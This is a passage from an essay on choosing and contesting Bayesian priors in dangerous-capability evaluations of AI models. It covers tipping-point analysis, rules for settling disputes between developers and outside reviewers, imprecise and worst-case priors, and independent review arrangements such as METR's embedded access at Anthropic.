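Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also used the wrong scale for benchmark scores, and later realised that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. The rises from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20% are similar on the logit scale (0.7 and 0.8), which is a good reason to extrapolate on that scale.

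Some forecasts also expected too much. According to Todd, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has admitted that his predictions about AI and jobs were wrong. The older record is mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones and judged their forecasts "just right" overall, whereas Planned Obsolescence found that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

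All the underestimates in the table are for tests that AI models take by themselves, and both overestimates are about how many novices would complete laboratory tasks, with or without AI. It would make sense to raise forecasts of benchmark and agent results, but not to apply the same correction to a study of novices. There is little evidence for this distinction, however. The benchmark forecasts cover a single period of fast progress, so they probably share one mistake, and both Active Site errors come from one trial.

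The size of the errors is clearer than their direction. The seven errors in the table have a root-mean-square size of 1.7 logits. A normal prior with that spread, centred on a success rate of 16%, has a 95% range from under 1% to 84%. Forecasts made only weeks before a test may be more accurate, but those for Active Site were badly wrong even though the trial was already under way. Until forecasters have a better record on evaluations of this kind, their judgement can justify moving the centre of a prior, but not making it narrow.

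### Sceptical and alarmed priors

Evaluators can also choose a prior that represents a view the results should be able to change. In medicine, a sceptical prior typically centres on no benefit and makes a large benefit improbable, while an enthusiastic prior centres on the benefit researchers hope for. If a trial's results would convince even a sceptic that the treatment works, the case for stopping early is strong. Freedman, Spiegelhalter and Parmar, in *The what, why and how of bayesian clinical trials monitoring*, applied sceptical priors this way to a trial of a colorectal cancer treatment.

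*Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) compared two conflicting priors for a trial of neutron therapy against conventional radiotherapy for pelvic cancers. One came from interviews in 1988 with ten clinicians and physicists who had seen none of the trial's results. They gave a 26% probability that neutrons were better by enough to justify routine use, and a 28% probability that neutrons were worse. This prior carried as much weight as data on 48 deaths. The other prior came from earlier randomised trials, strongly favoured conventional treatment, and carried as much weight as data on 138 deaths.

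After 59 deaths in the new trial, patients on conventional radiotherapy were dying at about two thirds the rate of those on neutrons. Even with the experts' more hopeful prior, the probability of a worthwhile benefit from neutrons was 0.004. The monitoring committee approved the decision to stop recruiting patients, and someone holding either prior could have agreed.

An alarmed prior, which makes a dangerous skill probable, counteracts an AI developer's hopes. For a threshold of 0.2, a sceptic who doubted that the AI model had the skill might choose Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 5%, while an alarmed reviewer might choose Beta(3, 7), with a mean of 30%. After 2 successes in 20 attempts, their exceedance probabilities would be 0.01 and 0.28. With *c* at 0.1, both would clear an AI model with no successes and act on one with five or more, so they would disagree only if it had one to four.

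A plan could let the developer treat the threshold as not crossed only if the analysis using the alarmed prior supports that conclusion. With 20 trials, an AI model with a true success rate of 5% would pass this test only 36% of the time. With 60 trials, the test would allow up to 7 successes, and the same model would pass about 99% of the time.

These priors need not rest on any evidence, and a strong enough one makes the test pointless. Beta(30, 70) has the same mean as the alarmed prior but the weight of 100 trials. Under it, an AI model that failed all 20 trials would still have an exceedance probability of 0.90. The plan should therefore limit how many trials any such prior can be worth, for example to half the number the evaluator intends to run.

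## How outside reviewers could contest a prior

Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by noting that analysts state them before running the analysis, so other researchers can criticise them. But publishing a prior does not guarantee that anyone will criticise it. Luettgau and colleagues' narrow prior on the spread between domains, described earlier, has been public since 2025, yet Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who specialise in software reliability, list the framework's priors as "uniform" in a table comparing methods.

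### What reviewers need

Reviewers need the whole prior, including the priors on any spread parameters, and the code that turns it into a decision, so that they can substitute another prior and see what changes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar view from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

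Reviewers also need the earlier results, including any that the developer left out of the prior. Carro and colleagues complain that recent reports from the largest developers give very little information about whether a model was also tested on benchmarks that the report omits. If a developer tested its previous model with five sets of tools and based the prior only on results from the set that performed worst, reviewers would need the full records to discover this.

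Reviewers need time to object to a prior before the new trials begin, because once the results are in, both sides can work out which prior leads to which decision. Outside testing has often started too late for such objections. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final version of an AI model, shortly before its release.

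*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. It lists three assumptions behind tests of existing AI models: that evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that an AI model that fails the test tasks also can't do the dangerous ones, and that evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. The list, which the paper describes as incomplete, doesn't include priors. But the third assumption affects any prior based on old results, because an earlier AI model may have scored badly only because its prompts were poor.

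Under their proposal, development of a high-risk system would stop unless the assumptions very probably held. They also think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a regulator who applied the rule literally would have to halt much development now. A dispute over a prior can be settled less drastically, because the evaluator can run the analysis without the developer's old results if the developer cannot justify counting them.

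Published proposals cover registering plans and reviewing assumptions, but not what happens when a developer and a reviewer still disagree about a prior. The contest and the settlement rules that follow are hypothetical.

### Finding the weight that changes the decision

In the previous section's example, τ is 0.2 and *c* is 0.1. The old AI model succeeded in 1 of 38 trials and the new version succeeded in 2 of 20. The developer counts the old trials in full and gets an exceedance probability of 0.001. A reviewer who ignores them and uses a uniform prior gets 0.18, which would require action.

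A tipping-point analysis finds the prior at which the decision changes. If each old trial counts as a fraction *a* of a new one, as in a power prior, the posterior is Beta(3 + *a*, 19 + 37*a*). Its exceedance probability is 0.1 when *a* is about 0.12. At that value, the 38 old trials count for slightly less than five new ones. The reviewer and the developer therefore need to agree only on whether the 38 old trials are more informative about the new version than five new trials would be.

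The two sides can do the same calculation for every possible result before testing starts:

| Successes in 20 new trials | The developer acts if the weight on old trials is below |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | never acts |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.92 |
| 7 or more | always acts |

The prior affects the decision only if the new version succeeds between two and six times. The chance of that is 26% if its true success rate is 5%, and 61% if the rate is 10%. If reviewers have time to contest the prior for only one of two task families, they could use such figures to choose the one where it is more likely to affect the decision.

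The tipping point depends on the form of the prior. With a mixture of the old results and a uniform prior, the decision after 2 successes changes when the starting weight on the old results is about 0.20. That weight is the probability that the old results are relevant at all, so it is not directly comparable to *a*.

### Asking how alike the two versions are

Whether *a* should be above or below 0.12 depends partly on how much the success rate actually changed between versions. If the old version's true rate was 5% and the new version's is about 20%, Reznik's formula for the weight that predicts best gives *a* = 0.12. A reviewer who wants a lower weight on these grounds is in effect claiming that the success rate has at least quadrupled.

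Past progress gives some evidence on this. On the scale that Liu and colleagues estimated from software tasks, ability rises by about 0.85 units every six months. If an AI model succeeds on 5% of tasks with a discrimination of 1, a model released six months later would be expected to succeed on about 11% of them. The formula then gives a weight of 0.37 and the exceedance probability is 0.03, so the developer does not act. If the second model is released a year later instead, its expected success rate is 22%, the weight falls to 0.10, and the exceedance probability is 0.11, so the developer acts.

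The two sides would then argue about release dates and about whether hacking ability has grown as fast as software ability. Both are easier to investigate than whether a prior is "reasonable". If they accept the trend, though, they would do better to centre the prior on the rate the trend predicts, because discounting the old results weakens the prior but leaves it centred too low.

A reviewer may also doubt the old results. If the developer has since improved its tools, the evaluator can rerun the old AI model with the improved tools. If it now succeeds in 5 of 20 trials, the earlier 1 in 38 would be a poor measure of what even the old version could do, and the developer would have little reason to use it as evidence about the new version. At $200 a trial, the check costs $4,000. The same money would pay for 20 more trials of the new version, which is usually a better use of it unless the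 old version's results will form the prior for several evaluations.

### Rules for settling what remains

Some disagreements about the prior will remain no matter how much evidence there is about past versions, so the plan needs a rule for them. The simplest rule is to use the most cautious prior, which means that the developer acts if any accepted prior gives an exceedance probability of at least *c*. Another is to average the probabilities across the accepted priors.

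A third rule requires every prior in a panel to lead to the same decision. The statisticians Robert Kass and Joel Greenhouse used the phrase "community of priors" for the range of priors that reasonable people might hold. If all of these priors lead to the same decision, nobody has to choose between them, but the plan has to specify what happens if they don't. In the table, the evaluator runs another 20 trials and then uses the most cautious prior to make the decision.

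| Rule | Decision after 2 of 20 | False alarms at a true rate of 10% | Misses at a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's prior alone | No action | 0.2% | 61% |
| Most cautious prior decides | Action | 61% | 0.8% |
| Average of the two probabilities | No action | 32% | 4% |
| Both priors must agree, otherwise 20 more trials | More trials | 33% | 0.9% |

The agreement rule produces about as many false alarms as averaging and far fewer misses, but the evaluator must run the extra trials about 60% of the time at either success rate. Letting the most cautious prior decide is almost as safe and needs no extra trials, but it would trigger action for most AI models with a true rate of 10%, half the threshold.

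Both reviewers and the developer can manipulate these rules. If the most cautious prior decides, a reviewer can force action by proposing an extreme one, such as the Beta(30, 70) prior described earlier, unless the plan limits how much weight a prior can have. The developer can try to influence who the reviewers are, since a sympathetic reviewer would propose only priors that the developer can accept.

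Averaging the probabilities from each prior gives more influence to the side that submits more priors. After 3 successes in 20, the developer's probability is 0.005 and the reviewer's is 0.37, so the average is 0.19 and the developer acts. If the developer adds two near-copies of its own prior to the panel, the average drops to just under 0.10 and the developer does not act. Fixing each side's total share in advance prevents this, but either side can still exaggerate its prior. After 2 successes in 20, replacing the reviewer's uniform prior with Beta(30, 70) raises the average from 0.09 to 0.48.

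The evaluator could average the priors into a mixture before the test, so that the results shift weight towards whichever prior predicted them better. After 2 successes in 20, a mixture of the developer's prior and Beta(30, 70) gives 0.18 instead of 0.48. This protects somewhat against exaggeration, but the developer would still have to act.

Duplicate priors make no difference under the agreement rule, but a single extreme prior can prevent agreement. A reviewer could use one to stop the developer from ever clearing the AI model, and a developer could use one to block a finding that the threshold has been crossed. The default after a disagreement is therefore the most important part of this rule. The developer gains from every delay if it may carry on as normal until the panel agrees, but it has a reason to settle quickly if it must treat the threshold as crossed in the meantime.

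### Testing until the priors agree

More trials reduce the influence of any fixed prior. The next table compares the same developer and reviewer after different numbers of new trials. The developer still gives the 38 old trials full weight.

| New trials | Reviewer acts from | Developer acts from | Chance they disagree if the true rate is 10% | If it is 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 successes | 7 successes | 61% | 84% |
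| 40 | 5 successes | 10 successes | 37% | 70% |
| 100 | 15 successes | 21 successes | 7% | 57% |

If the true rate were 10%, 80 further trials would settle most disputes, at a cost of $16,000. If it were 18%, the two sides would still disagree more often than not after 100 trials, because even a weak prior has some influence when results are close to the threshold. Testing until everyone agreed could therefore take a very long time.

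Open-ended testing also lets either side choose when to stop. A developer could declare agreement at the first favourable result, or a reviewer could keep asking for another batch. The plan should fix the batch size and the maximum number of trials. Evaluators should simulate the whole procedure, because checking the results repeatedly changes the error rates. The plan also needs a final rule for disputes that remain after the last batch.

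The extra trials must use new tasks of the same kind. If the evaluator repeats the original 20 tasks, the two priors may lead to similar estimates of the AI model's success rate on those tasks while its success rate on similar tasks remains uncertain. A developer that supplied easier or harder tasks for the second batch could also change the result, so the evaluator should draw both batches at random from one registered list.

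### Replacing one prior with a set

Evaluators can use a set of priors instead of one and report the range of answers, an approach called imprecise probability. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied it to AI evaluation in a method called HIP-LLM.

The paper illustrates the idea with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 flips. A single Beta(2, 2) prior gives a posterior mean of 0.36. If both parameters can be anywhere between 1 and 3, the paper reports that the posterior mean ranges from 0.31 to 0.38, but the extreme cases, Beta(1, 3) and Beta(3, 1), give 0.29 and 0.43.

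HIP-LLM is a hierarchical model for success rates in broad domains, such as coding, that contain related subdomains. Within a domain, each subdomain's success rate follows a beta distribution with mean *μ* and weight *ν*, where *ν* works like a number of earlier trials. The analyst gives *μ* a beta prior and *ν* a gamma prior, with a range instead of a single value for each prior's two parameters. The software fits the model for many combinations within those ranges and reports the lowest and highest results. It then combines the subdomains according to how often users are expected to need each one.

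Ranges are meant to make vague opinions easier to express, but they can misstate those opinions. In one example, an assessor believes that the average success rate is between 0.8 and 0.9, and the paper represents this by letting *a* run from 8 to 18 and *b* from 2 to 4. But *a* = 8 with *b* = 4 gives a mean of 0.67. Reviewers should therefore check the extreme combinations in a set of priors for opinions that nobody intended to include.

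The main experiments applied HIP-LLM to four AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same coding and reasoning benchmarks that Luettgau and colleagues had used. For each domain, the software tried 160 combinations of parameters. On the reasoning benchmarks, the mix of tasks affected GPT-4o's overall rate much more than Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-4o scored 91% on one benchmark and 55% on the other, so its overall rate depended heavily on how often users would need each kind of task. A reviewer of a dangerous-capability evaluation could similarly object that the result depends on the weights given to its task families.

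Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also simulated data with a known overall success rate of 58.6%. In the smaller simulation, with 1,900 trials across four subdomains and the correct mix of tasks, the medians from different priors ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. The widest 90% interval was 54.5% to 61.0%, compared with 54.6% to 60.1% for their version of HiBayES, so allowing for a set of priors widened the interval by about a fifth.

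The results for the larger simulation contain an error. With the correct mix of tasks, the reported medians run from 57.8% to 58.0%, but the 90% interval starts at 58.3%. The interval starts at the lowest 5th percentile under any of the priors, so it cannot start above any of the medians. The same problem appears in the results for an approximate mix of tasks. The paper also gives one set of estimates for each sample size and no error rates over repeated simulations, so it does not establish how often the bounds contain the true value.

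Even the smaller simulation had at least 100 trials in every subdomain, so the priors had little effect on the results. They matter more in an evaluation with 20 trials. In the dispute over the old results, allowing every weight from 0 to 1 for the old trials gives exceedance probabilities from 0.001 to 0.18. That range includes the cutoff of 0.1, so the bounds don't settle whether the developer should act. If both sides agree to give the old trials a weight of at least 0.2, the upper bound falls to 0.07 and the developer does not act.

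The ranges that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used in their main experiments would be far too wide for such a small test. With 2 successes in 20 on one task family, they would give exceedance probabilities from under 0.1 to over 0.9. Evaluators who want to use a set of priors should calculate in advance how often its bounds would fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. They also need a rule for that outcome, and a rule that uses the upper bound bases the decision on the most cautious prior.

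Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do not set a capability threshold, and they say their method should not be used for agentic workflows in which memory or tool use makes one task's outcome depend on another's. Evaluators could avoid some of this dependence by starting each trial in a fresh environment, but they would need a different statistical model for an agent that keeps notes between tasks.

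### Worst-case priors from safety-critical software

Engineers who assess software for nuclear plants and other dangerous settings have a related method, conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues helped develop. The assessors state one or two beliefs they can defend, rather than a full prior. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the analysis uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

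This could shorten an argument about an AI model, because the two sides would have to agree on much less. Suppose they agree only that there is a 90% probability that the success rate is at most 10%. The new version then fails all 20 trials. In the worst case, the 90% sits at a rate of exactly 10% and the remaining 10% sits just above the threshold of 20%. The chance of 20 failures is 12.2% at the lower rate and 1.2% at the higher one, so the exceedance probability is

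(0.1 × 0.012) / (0.1 × 0.012 + 0.9 × 0.122) ≈ 0.01.

The developer can therefore clear the AI model without anyone having to defend a complete prior.

After 2 successes in 20, the same agreement puts no limit on the exceedance probability. It requires only that 90% of the prior probability be on success rates of at most 10%. A prior could put that 90% at a success rate of zero, which the two successes rule out, and the rest above the threshold, so the worst-case exceedance probability is 1. If the two sides also agree that the 90% lies between success rates of 2% and 10%, the worst case falls to 0.22, which still requires action.

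The method suits software testing because engineers often have to judge a system from a long run without failures. The equivalent in a capability evaluation is a run without successes. The method could therefore be a good way to clear AI models that solve no tasks, but once a model has a few successes, the two sides would have to agree on more and more about the prior.

### Who could review

Reviewers would need access to confidential results, which at least one developer has begun to provide. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports that the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the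 team's conclusions.

These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

The reported terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR cover access and publication, not approval of analysis plans. An embedded reviewer could read a prior if the developer had written one down, and could later publish an objection to it. But those terms do not require the developer to show the prior to anyone before testing, or to change it if a reviewer objects.

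Outside teams can also test a model themselves, without using the developer's prior. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered areas such as offensive cybersecurity and planning laboratory work. The company describes this testing as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to assess a capability. Such a team could choose its own prior and publish its own exceedance probability. Readers would then have a second estimate, but without a rule for combining the two results, the developer could follow whichever it prefers.

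Redactions could also hide the substance of a dispute. For its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A reviewer in a similar position could say that the developer's prior was too optimistic but might be unable to publish the old results that showed it. Plans could address this by requiring the prior, the reviewer's alternative and the tipping point to be public. Readers would learn that the decision depended on a weight of 0.12, which would reveal little about how the developer trained its AI model.

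The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration shows what readers can miss without such figures. The company's public report in August put the acceleration factor below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version put the central estimate only just below two and described a higher overall factor as plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If Anthropic had published a probability that the factor exceeded two, with the assumptions behind it, there would have been less room to dispute the wording.

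METR's reviews are also a precedent for objections that lead to changes. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews of the automated research section in Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers also drew on material from a previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A dispute over a prior could follow the same process if it took place before the trials.

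Some critics doubt that such reviewers are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but this rule does not cover social ties.

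The objection about authority is more serious in a dispute over a prior. Reviewers with social ties can still point out that a decision depends on whether 38 old trials are worth five new ones, and anyone with the counts can check the arithmetic. But being right doesn't help reviewers if the developer can ignore them. A plan could give them limited authority by stating that their prior applies, up to the agreed limit on its weight, if the two sides have not settled by a fixed date. The developer could still abandon the plan, so Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require the review of assumptions.
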